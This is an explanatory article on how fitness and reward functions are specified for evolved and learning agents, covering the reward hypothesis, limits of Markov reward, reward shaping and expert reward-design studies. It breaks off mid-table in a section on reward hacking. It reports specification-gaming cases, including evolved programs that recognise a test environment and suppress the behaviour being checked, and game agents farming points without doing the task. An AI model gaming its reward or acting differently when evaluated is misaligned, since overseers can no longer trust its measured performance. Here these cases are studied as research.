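# Hand-written and learned objectives for evolved and learning agents

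## What are fitness and reward functions, and who has to specify them?

Fitness functions and reward functions both express a goal in numbers. Fitness functions are used in evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that vary and select candidate solutions over many generations. A fitness function scores an agent over its whole life, and the score determines which agents are copied or have offspring. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. A reward function gives the agent a number at each step, and the agent's learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the long-run total.

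Fitness and reward both shape how animals behave. A bird learns where the food is during its own life because eating feels good to it. Eating feels good because of selection over many generations of earlier birds, and nobody had to specify it. With artificial agents, an engineer usually writes the fitness function, the reward function or both. The agent then pursues what the engineer wrote, which may differ from what the engineer wanted. When an agent scores well without achieving the intended purpose, researchers call it specification gaming.

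### A forager and its numbers

A simulated forager lives on a grid of squares, some of which hold berry bushes. The forager is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the forager observes a state, for instance where it stands, whether it is hungry and whether there is a berry in front of it. It then takes an action, such as moving, eating or mating, and the environment changes to a new state. The forager's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In the simplest case, the policy is a table with one entry per state.

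The reward function in this example pays 1 whenever the forager eats a berry and 0 at every other step. The number grades what happened without telling the forager which action would have been better, so it has to try things. The learning algorithm also looks past the next berry. It tries to increase the sum of all future rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

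$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a berry eaten now counts as 1, one eaten at the next step as 0.9, and one eaten twenty steps from now as about 0.12.

The forager's fitness is the number of offspring it has produced by the time it dies. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, allow any fitness function that turns the history of a lifetime into a single number. They exclude the discount factor, which is a feature of the learner, so a forager's last offspring counts as much as its first.

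A forager rewarded for eating berries can earn a high total reward and still have a fitness of zero, if it dies without offspring. The berry reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what selection acts on, and it relates to fitness because a starving forager does not breed. An engineer could make reward match fitness by giving one point per birth instead, but Singh and colleagues found that translating fitness directly into reward can leave an agent less fit than a different reward would.

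### Why reward is not value

Newcomers to reinforcement learning often confuse reward with value. A value function is the agent's learned prediction of the discounted reward still to come from a given state. Suppose the forager stands on a square from which it will eat one berry, on the third step, and then nothing more. Standing there gives no reward, but the square has a value of $0.9^2$, or 0.81. Conversely, eating the last berry in a barren corner of the grid gives a reward of 1 but leaves the forager in a state of low value.

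The reward function supplies rewards directly, whereas the agent has to estimate values from experience. A common way to do so is temporal difference learning, which compares predictions at two successive steps. If the forager goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives $r$ on the way, it updates its estimate $V$ by

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1 and let all values start at zero. The first berry lifts the value of the square in front of the bush from 0 to 0.1. The next time the forager steps onto that square from the one beside it, the neighbouring square rises to 0.009, although no berry ever grew there. As Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, explain, many repetitions carry a single reward backwards along the whole chain of states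 that lead to it.

The difference between values and rewards matters to whoever designs the agent. A value is a prediction, so further experience tends to correct it if it is wrong. But the agent's learning algorithm uses the reward as the standard for making corrections, so a wrong reward stays wrong however long the agent learns. If berries turn poisonous and the reward function still gives a reward of 1 for eating each one, a longer training run will make the forager better at finding and eating poisonous berries.

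Psychologists similarly distinguish primary reward, which works from birth because of its past relevance to reproductive success, from secondary reward, which an animal acquires by learning that one thing predicts another. Singh and colleagues match the reward function to primary reward and the value function to secondary reward. The two are hard to tell apart by introspection, since a sweet taste could be good in itself or a prediction of something good, but experiments can separate them. A secondary reward stops being rewarding unless it continues to be paired with the primary reward it predicts, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without any such pairing. Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar spaces when they could eat, and children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues conclude that exploration,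 like food, is rewarding from the start, which makes it part of the animal's reward function.

### Where an animal's reward comes from

An animal's own nervous system produces the reward signal that drives its learning. After an animal tastes a berry, the signal is strong if the animal is hungry and weak if it has just eaten, even though the berry is the same. Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning are misleading as pictures of an animal because they show the agent sending actions to the environment and the environment sending rewards back.

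Singh and colleagues therefore split the environment in two. The external environment contains the bushes and the predators. The internal environment contains the animal's body, including the circuits that compute reward. The agent, in the reinforcement learning sense, is then only the part of the animal that learns and decides, and all of its reward signals come from inside the animal. The mathematics doesn't change, but the reward function is now a trait of the animal, like leg length, which can vary between individuals and which offspring can inherit.

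Homeostatic theories hold that reward comes from the feedback control that keeps energy, temperature and other vital quantities within the range an animal can survive. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) find this account better grounded in biology than an abstract reward number, but point out that it doesn't by itself explain what set the target values, such as the temperature the body defends. For that, homeostatic theories also turn to evolution. Hamidi and Deacon note that in artificial intelligence, the engineer provides the reward function.

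### Two nested loops

Selection and learning fit together as one loop inside another. For the forager, the whole arrangement takes a few lines:

```
start with a population of foragers, each with inherited traits
    (a reward function, a learning rate, a body)

repeat for every generation:                      # outer loop
    for every forager:
        start life with an untrained policy
        repeat for every step of its life:        # inner loop
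            observe the state and take an action
            compute the reward with the inherited reward function
            adjust the values and the policy
        fitness = number of offspring at death
    fill the next generation with mutated copies of the traits
        of the fitter foragers
```

The outer loop selects the reward function and the other inherited traits. The inner loop holds these fixed and learns a policy under them. How well the forager does over its lifetime then determines how many copies of its traits pass to the next generation.

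The inner loop learns from a state, an action and a reward after every step, while the outer loop gets only one number per life. Moriarty and colleagues illustrate the difference with a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in one corner, moves only right or down, and collects the points in each square it enters. A value-learning method keeps a table of 50 estimates, one for each of the two moves in each of the 25 squares, and adjusts an estimate after every move. An evolutionary method tries out a complete policy and adds up its points, which come to 17 for the best route, without recording which squares earned them. If the world is partly random, even that total is unreliable, and the method has to average over several trials.

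The outer loop is slow and assigns credit coarsely. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the reported score of a reward function is an average over 200 simulated lives of 10,000 steps each, or two million steps of experience. A forager with three offspring passes on its useful and useless traits together, because the number of offspring doesn't show which traits helped.

In return, the outer loop covers many lives. Berry bushes may be in different places in each life, so a forager has to learn where they are each time, but berries are nourishing in every life. Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to capture what holds across environments, and the value function to capture what holds in the individual's own environment.

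In the pseudocode, offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, but in some real systems they do. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) surveys methods that combine the two loops. In the kind Bai and colleagues call Darwinian, each generation inherits settings such as the learning rate but starts learning from scratch, as the forager does here. In the Lamarckian kind, offspring also inherit the learned policy. Bai and colleagues consider the Darwinian kind inefficient because each generation discards what the previous one learned. Engineers can choose either kind, while animals start life with an evolved reward system and most of their learning still to do.

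### Who supplies the objective

The loops do not specify where the fitness and reward functions come from. These functions can come from several sources, and each source leaves a person with different choices to get right. Those choices are the design burden, and the question throughout is how large it is under each source and what it consists of.

A person can write the objective by hand, such as "one point per berry". If the forager should also save energy and keep away from cliffs, the reward function needs more terms, and each term needs a weight. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) lists this manual balancing as the drawback of hand-designed rewards. The person must also think of everything that matters, because the forager's learning algorithm gives no weight to anything the terms leave out.

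When a goal is too hard to write down, a program can learn it from people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's true reward function is too complex to write out exactly, so the agent always works with a proxy. One way to get a proxy is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, record which clip they choose, and fit a neural network to the choices. The network, known as a reward model, then supplies the reward. Engineers use this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models. For the forager, a person would watch many pairs of foraging clips and pick the better one in each. Nobody has to write the goal as a formula, but somebody still has to decide whom to ask and which clips to show, and the judgements may not hold for behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

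A third possibility is to search for the reward function automatically, which makes the outer loop an engineering tool. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) defines the task as finding, among all candidate reward functions, the one whose trained agent scores highest on a separate measure of performance. That measure is the outer metric, which the paper calls fitness. *R^2E* (2026) describes a system modelled on breeding, in which a language model receives the program code of the two best reward functions found so far and writes an offspring that combines parts of both with some mutations. The engineer no longer has to guess how many points a berry should earn, but has to supply an outer metric that measures the right thing. The 2025 paper allows for a metric that is itself "determined automatically", which raises the same question about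 whatever determines the metric.

Moriarty and colleagues write that the user of an evolutionary search has to decide how to encode the candidates as well as how to assess their fitness, and they call the encoding the most critical choice. A search cannot return a reward for something that its encoding cannot express. Singh and colleagues likewise began their experiments by fixing the learning algorithm, the fitness function, the set of environments and the range of reward functions that the search could reach.

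One approach, inspired by nature, is to drop the task-specific goal and have an agent compute its reward from its own survival and reproduction. The forager would receive points for being alive and for each of its living young, and it could discover that berries are good without a programmer having to decide so. The programmer would still have to decide what counts as offspring and whether grandchildren count too, and would have to give the forager a way to observe all this. Animals cannot perceive their own fitness. Their rewards respond to things they can perceive that were correlated with fitness in the past, such as sweetness.

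Finally, the objective can stay implicit. If foragers use energy on every step and every birth, and die when they run out, the pseudocode no longer needs the two lines that count offspring and fill the next generation, because the next generation consists of whoever was born. Hamidi and Deacon describe artificial evolution of this sort, in which individuals only have to meet a threshold of viability and no score ranks the survivors. Bai and colleagues mention a related method, novelty search, for problems that have no explicit objective function. A person still builds the world, and its rules determine which foragers survive and reproduce. If births take too little energy, foragers that breed at once and never learn to find food may crowd out the rest. And if the person wanted the berries brought to a collection point, foragers that bring them have no advantage unless the person has made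 survival depend on it.

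## Does a correct reward function always exist?

People can write, learn or search for the right reward function only if one exists. Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that one does. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

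Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) go further in *Reward is enough*. They propose that perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to maximise reward, and that an agent could acquire them by learning to maximise reward through trial and error. This claim concerns what an agent can learn from reward, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward function can express. A reward function might express a goal perfectly even if learning to achieve that goal is too hard.

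Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to expressing reward as a single number. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they treat methods with several separate rewards as solutions to special cases, which Vamplew and colleagues dispute. But suppose a forager needs both berries and water. One policy brings 10 berries and no water, another brings 10 units of water and no berries, and a third brings 4 of each. The owner may well want the third, but no weighted sum selects it. With weight $w$ on berries and $1-w$ on water, the third policy scores 4, and the better of the other two always scores at least 5. A single number still works if the reward, given at nightfall, equals the smaller of the two amounts, provided the forager's state includes what it has gathered so far. The example is therefore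 a stronger objection to adding up weighted rewards step by step than to single-number rewards in general.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is everything the agent observed and did, in order. Because chance affects what happens, the preference must also cover lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of a good history or a bad one. Four of their five conditions are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice.

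Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent is different from having no view, so someone who cannot say whether a just outcome is better than, worse than or exactly as good as a merciful one has a goal that fails this condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise argues that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals whose parts are all comparable on one scale.

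Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Three owners voting on foraging routes can produce them even if each owner's preferences are consistent. If the owners rank the routes ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Independence is less obvious. If the owner prefers A to B, then the owner must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. Goals with a limit on some average can violate this. Say the owner wants as many berries as possible on average, as long as the forager uses no more than 10 units of energy on average:

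| Plan | Berries | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 4 | 10 |
| Long trip | 8 | 12 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 4 |
| Coin toss: short trip or home | 2 | 7 |
| Coin toss: long trip or home | 4 | 8 |

The short trip is preferred to the long one because the long one breaks the limit. But both coin tosses stay within the limit, and the one that includes the long trip brings more berries, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the hypothesis does not cover some constrained problems, a type that engineers often pose.

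Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. An owner violates continuity if they prefer a safe trip to the forager staying at home, but would not accept even the smallest risk of it falling off a cliff for any number of berries. For this owner, staying at home is worse than a safe trip but better than every lottery that includes a fall, so no lottery between the two is exactly as good as staying at home.

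If a preference meets these four conditions, it has a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each history, and ranking lotteries by their average utility matches the person's preferences. A reward function is then easy to construct by rewarding each step with the amount it raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

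Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. For that, the preference must meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the gap between them by a factor that depends on that step alone. In terms of utility, for a step $t$ followed by a history $h$,

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

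where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount that may differ from step to step.

An owner who wants a basket of berries in a single colour, and doesn't mind which, violates this condition. A red berry by itself is as good as a blue one, so $u(\text{red}) = u(\text{blue})$. After a red berry, another red one is better than a blue one. But under the formula, red then red is worth $r(\text{red}) + \gamma(\text{red})\,u(\text{red})$ and red then blue is worth $r(\text{red}) + \gamma(\text{red})\,u(\text{blue})$, which are equal because $u(\text{red}) = u(\text{blue})$.

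Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward represents a preference if and only if all five conditions hold. They extend the result to cases where the designer holds the preference and can observe things the agent cannot. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people's choices violate the classic axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is a fair defence of the theorem, though an engineer who wants to know someone's goal often has little evidence besides that person's choices.

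### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define tasks by the behaviour a designer wants. The designer might describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent could take. For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward function that captures them.

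The single-colour basket is small enough to check by hand. A forager walks back and forth between a left patch and a right patch and picks one berry per visit, either red (action 1) or blue (action 2). Its state is only which patch it is standing in. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the rewards for red and blue in the left patch, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the rewards in the right patch. Starting on the left, one round trip earns:

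| Left patch | Right patch | Reward per round trip | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | $x_1 + \gamma y_1$ | yes |
| blue | blue | $x_2 + \gamma y_2$ | yes |
| red | blue | $x_1 + \gamma y_2$ | no |
| blue | red | $x_2 + \gamma y_1$ | no |

The two acceptable policies together earn $x_1 + x_2 + \gamma(y_1 + y_2)$, and so do the two mixed ones. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal and earn the maximum, $M$. The mixed policies then earn $2M$ between them, and since neither can earn more than $M$, each earns exactly $M$. So any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes the mixed policies optimal too. Even if the acceptable policies are allowed to earn different amounts, they can't both earn more than each of the mixed ones, because the two pairs have the same total.

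Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the agent should take a different action in each state. They also mention an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. To see how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. People don't ask for random sets of policies in practice, so the shares are little guide to real tasks, but they show that the failures are not confined to a few contrived examples.

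Adding the colour of the last berry to the state solves the basket problem, because the reward function can then give 1 for each berry that matches the previous one. A forager that always picks the same colour receives 1 per visit after the first, and one that alternates receives nothing. Adding memory also works for some goals that involve risk. Suppose the forager receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses to take 0 or 1 more, and its owner scores a policy by the average total minus three times the variance. Always taking 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Taking 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 gives a total of 1 every time, for a score of 1. The best choice depends on the first amount, so the state has to include it.

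Remembering one berry is enough in the basket example because only the last colour matters. A reward that depended on the full order of 20 red or blue berries would have to distinguish about a million sequences. Memory doesn't help with a goal that fails one of the first four conditions, because there is then no utility function to divide into rewards for each step. A reward with several components can express more than a single-number reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some such reward can capture any given set of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state). Bowling and colleagues note that this added expressiveness comes from giving up at least one of their five conditions.

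### Many correct rewards for one task

If a task has one correct reward function, it has others too. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. Engineers use this freedom because a reward function can help the agent learn as well as define the task. Abel and colleagues call rewards that help the agent learn "bread crumbs". Adding them is known as reward shaping, and it can easily make the reward function define the wrong task.

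Klassen's (2016) slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on the 1999 paper of that name, give the example of a cyclist who can ride forwards or backwards along a row of four positions, with a goal beyond the last. Every move along the row earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. There is no discounting. To speed up learning, an engineer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward along the row. Alternatively, the engineer could give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, give the goal a potential of 9, and add the change in potential to the reward for every move.

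| | No bonus | Naive progress bonus | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | **+1** | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the naive bonus, the cyclist gets a reward of 1 for every loop and can keep looping indefinitely. After 107 loops, it has more reward than it would have got by riding to the goal. With potentials, the cyclist loses on the way back whatever bonus it gained on the way out, so each loop reduces its total reward by 2, just as it did without any bonus. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away, and the bicycle went round in circles near the start.

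Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the potential form is safe in general. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and adds to the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over three steps, discounted as usual, the additions come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

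The potentials in the middle cancel over any number of steps $T$, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of every end state to zero. Either way, shaping adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every policy's total. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling, may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

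A potential can be completely wrong without changing which policy is best. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner given extra rewards based on a potential makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potential as its first estimates of value. A mistaken potential therefore does no more lasting harm than a mistaken first estimate. The equivalence is exact for learners that keep a table of values, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming it for neural networks.

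The theorem covers the best policy but not whether the agent will find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid to a goal with a reward of at most 1. They calculated that a naive bonus for moving closer makes moving back and forth forever between two neighbouring squares worth about 2.0, while in potential form one such loop is worth at most about 0.06. None of their 20 runs with the naive bonus learned the task. But on a map with a line of lava, agents died in 53% of early training episodes with a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, compared with 23% without shaping. The potentials were zero at end states and negative everywhere else, so halfway along the route, stepping into lava brought an immediate reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. The difference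 cancels over a whole episode, and dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. A potential based on the shortest walkable path helped on the lava map, but when the map had a wall and the agent had a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 runs with that potential never learned the task, while all the unshaped runs did. These experiments used small grids and a single learning algorithm, but they show that shaping can hinder learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged.

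Recent work has mostly tried to avoid having the engineer design the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets it from a model that processes images and text, and relies on the guarantee holding even if the model judges badly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) gets potentials from a language model and cautions that a bad one can slow learning without limit. Other researchers have allowed bonuses that aren't based on a potential. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 method, ADOPS, that accepts almost any exploration bonus and uses the agent's value estimates to correct it whenever it would make a worse action look better. ADOPS kept the benefit of such bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, where corrections based on potentials had failed to help.

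All of these methods protect the original reward, even if it is wrong. Finding a correct reward is a separate problem, even when one certainly exists. Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that returns a correct Markov reward or reports that there is none, but the designer must first supply the acceptable policies and a complete model of the environment. A five-by-five grid with two possible moves per square already has more than 33 million policies. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a correct reward in each of two environments but no single reward that is correct in both. Bowling and colleagues can compute a reward from a preference, but someone must first supply a preference that covers every lottery over histories. The owner of a household robot may have perfectly consistent preferences, so that a correct reward function exists, and still not know how many points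 to deduct for a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor.

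## What goes wrong when people write the objective by hand?

Anyone who writes an objective by hand has to turn what they want into something a program can measure, and selection or learning often raises the measurement without producing what they wanted. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that moved its joints, and its fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or a snake-like crawl, but the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to travel further. A falling tower is fast for a few seconds and much simpler to evolve than a working leg.

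In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) include Sims's creatures among 32 anecdotes about evolved programs, robots and simulated organisms. They suspect that the most common surprise in their field is that researchers select for something other than what they intended. The collection can't show how common this is, because the organisers asked colleagues for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions, which would leave out fitness functions that worked as planned.

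Changing a fitness function to stop one exploit sometimes opens another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some scores rose almost tenfold, because evolution had produced a long pole with a few large blocks on top, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air.

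Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and programs evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria made the inputs random, but programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

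### How much of the solution a fitness function contains

Sims stopped his creatures from falling for points by letting each body settle before the measurement began. To write that rule, he had to know one of the ways in which a body can move without walking. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, use this kind of knowledge to classify the fitness functions with which researchers had evolved robot controllers. Their scale runs from functions that more or less define the solution to functions that only check the result:

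| Class | What the designer supplies | Knowledge of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The correct output for each of many inputs | Very high |
| Behavioural | Terms for how the robot should act | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple ability to select for first, then harder ones | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Terms for what the robot achieves, usually mixed with terms for how it acts | Moderate |
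| Environmental incremental | One measure, applied in harder and harder surroundings | Moderate |
| Competitive | The result of a contest with other evolving robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Only whether, or how far, the robot completed the task | Very low |

Floreano and Mondada used a behavioural function in 1996 to evolve a small wheeled robot that drove around a maze without hitting the walls. At each moment, the robot scored

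$$f = \text{mean}(v_l, v_r)\,\bigl(1 - \sqrt{|v_l - v_r|}\bigr)\,(1 - s)$$

where $v_l$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the left and right wheels and $s$ is the strongest reading from its proximity sensors. Suppose all three run from 0 to 1. Driving straight at full speed in open space scores 1. Slowing one wheel to half speed in order to turn lowers the score to 0.22, and driving straight at full speed with a wall close enough to give a reading of 0.8 scores 0.2. The formula contains no count of collisions and no measure of distance covered. The designers had decided beforehand that a good robot drives fast, straight and away from walls. They were right, and after 50 generations the best robot could drive around indefinitely without a collision. But Nelson and colleagues point out that functions of this kind mostly optimise a strategy the designer already had.

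An aggregate function leaves the strategy open. For a robot that collects objects and brings them to a nest, it would count the objects at the nest when time runs out. But if the first generation has random controllers, none of them is likely to deliver anything, so all score zero and selection has no basis for favoring any of them. Nelson and colleagues call this the bootstrap problem. Designers can get around it with partial credit, for instance by scoring how close a robot came to a light it was supposed to reach. That brings back an assumption about the solution, in this case that closer is better, which may be false in a building full of walls and corridors.

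Designers can also make the environment easier at first. In one simulated experiment, robots had to find a peg, pick it up and drop it outside an arena, and their fitness was the time left when they finished. For the first 100 generations, each robot started with the peg already in its gripper. For the next 400, the peg lay right in front of the robot, and for the last 100 it started at a random position. The best controllers learned the whole task. The fitness function contained no hints about how to do it, but the researchers had to know the steps of a workable solution to choose the three starting conditions.

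Most of the functions that Nelson and colleagues surveyed were behavioural or tailored, and designers had arrived at them by trial and error. The most complex behaviours evolved by then combined three or four simple abilities. Several of these behaviours came from functions that included little knowledge of the solution, so elaborate scoring was not always necessary. The survey probably makes hand-written functions look more successful than they were, since, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, researchers rarely publish experiments in which no working controller evolved.

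### High rewards for the wrong behaviour

Agents that learn by reinforcement can go wrong in the same way within a single training run. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases from across machine learning, most of them told by the researchers involved. One of the best known comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The researchers used the game's own score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues note that the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different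 places. A designer could therefore have read the reward function carefully and still missed the fault.

In a benchmark based on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, teams of agents were supposed to defeat enemy units. The designers rewarded the agents for any loss of the enemy's hit points or shield points. Some enemies have shields that regrow, and the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot them down again. For example, if an enemy has 50 shield points and 50 hit points, killing it earns a reward of 100, while stripping its shield ten times earns 500. The naive progress bonus for the cyclist had the same fault, because the cyclist gained points for going forward and lost none for going back. Under potential-based shaping, the agents would have lost the reward for each shield point that regrew.

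Other experiments on the same benchmark left out the rewards for damage. The agents' rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently for them. The reward was for what the designers wanted, but the fault was in the environment, which they fixed by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues therefore separate flawed rewards from environments that lack a needed constraint, though they accept that the line is fuzzy, because a penalty for leaving the area would also have worked.

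The game *NetHack* shows why designers use proxies even when they can state the goal exactly. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but it happens so rarely that an agent with no other reward would have nothing to learn from. This is the bootstrap problem again. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

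### How experts design rewards

Most designers write a reward function, train an agent, look at what it does and then adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. According to the same paper, every publication covered in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on self-driving cars, reported the same practice.

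Booth and colleagues studied how well trial and error works by observing 30 experts as they chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function to train the best agent they could. The agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward of 1 for each such step would express the task exactly, but agents learn faster with extra rewards, such as one for not being thirsty.

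Fifty-three percent of the experts wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have ended up with the wrong behaviour. Booth and colleagues traced some of these mistakes to how the experts thought about reward. The experts tended to grade how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds up the grades over time.

A hand-written reward function can rank situations correctly and still favor the wrong behavior. For example, an expert might give 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. Over 20 steps, an agent that eats for 10, walks to the water for 5 while hungry and thirsty, and walks back for 5 while only hungry gets a total reward of $10 - 5 + 4 = 9$. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats is thirsty for about 2 of the 20 steps and gets $18 \times 0.8 - 2 = 12.4$. This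 reward function therefore makes it best to stay hungry forever.

Trial and error also ties a reward function to the learner the designer used. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it beats an alternative with one algorithm and its settings but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. By this definition, 68% of the experts overfit their rewards. In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions for the same kind of task while varying the algorithm, the learning rate and the discount factor. Some rewards that worked well with one combination worked badly with another, and the rankings were largely uncorrelated between combinations. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its reward function expresses the task, since a different algorithm might do badly with the same reward. These results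 all come from a tiny grid world, where the experts could easily work out what the agent should do, whereas designers of driving rewards have to consider far more situations.

### When can an agent game a proxy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of a safe proxy. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected total of the true reward. Suppose a forager makes one trip, and its owner values a red berry at 2 and a blue one at 1. The proxy ignores colour and gives 1 for any berry:

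| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always bring a red berry | 1 | 2 |
| Always bring a blue berry | 1 | 1 |
| Always stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Red berry with probability 0.6, otherwise stay at home | 0.6 | 1.2 |

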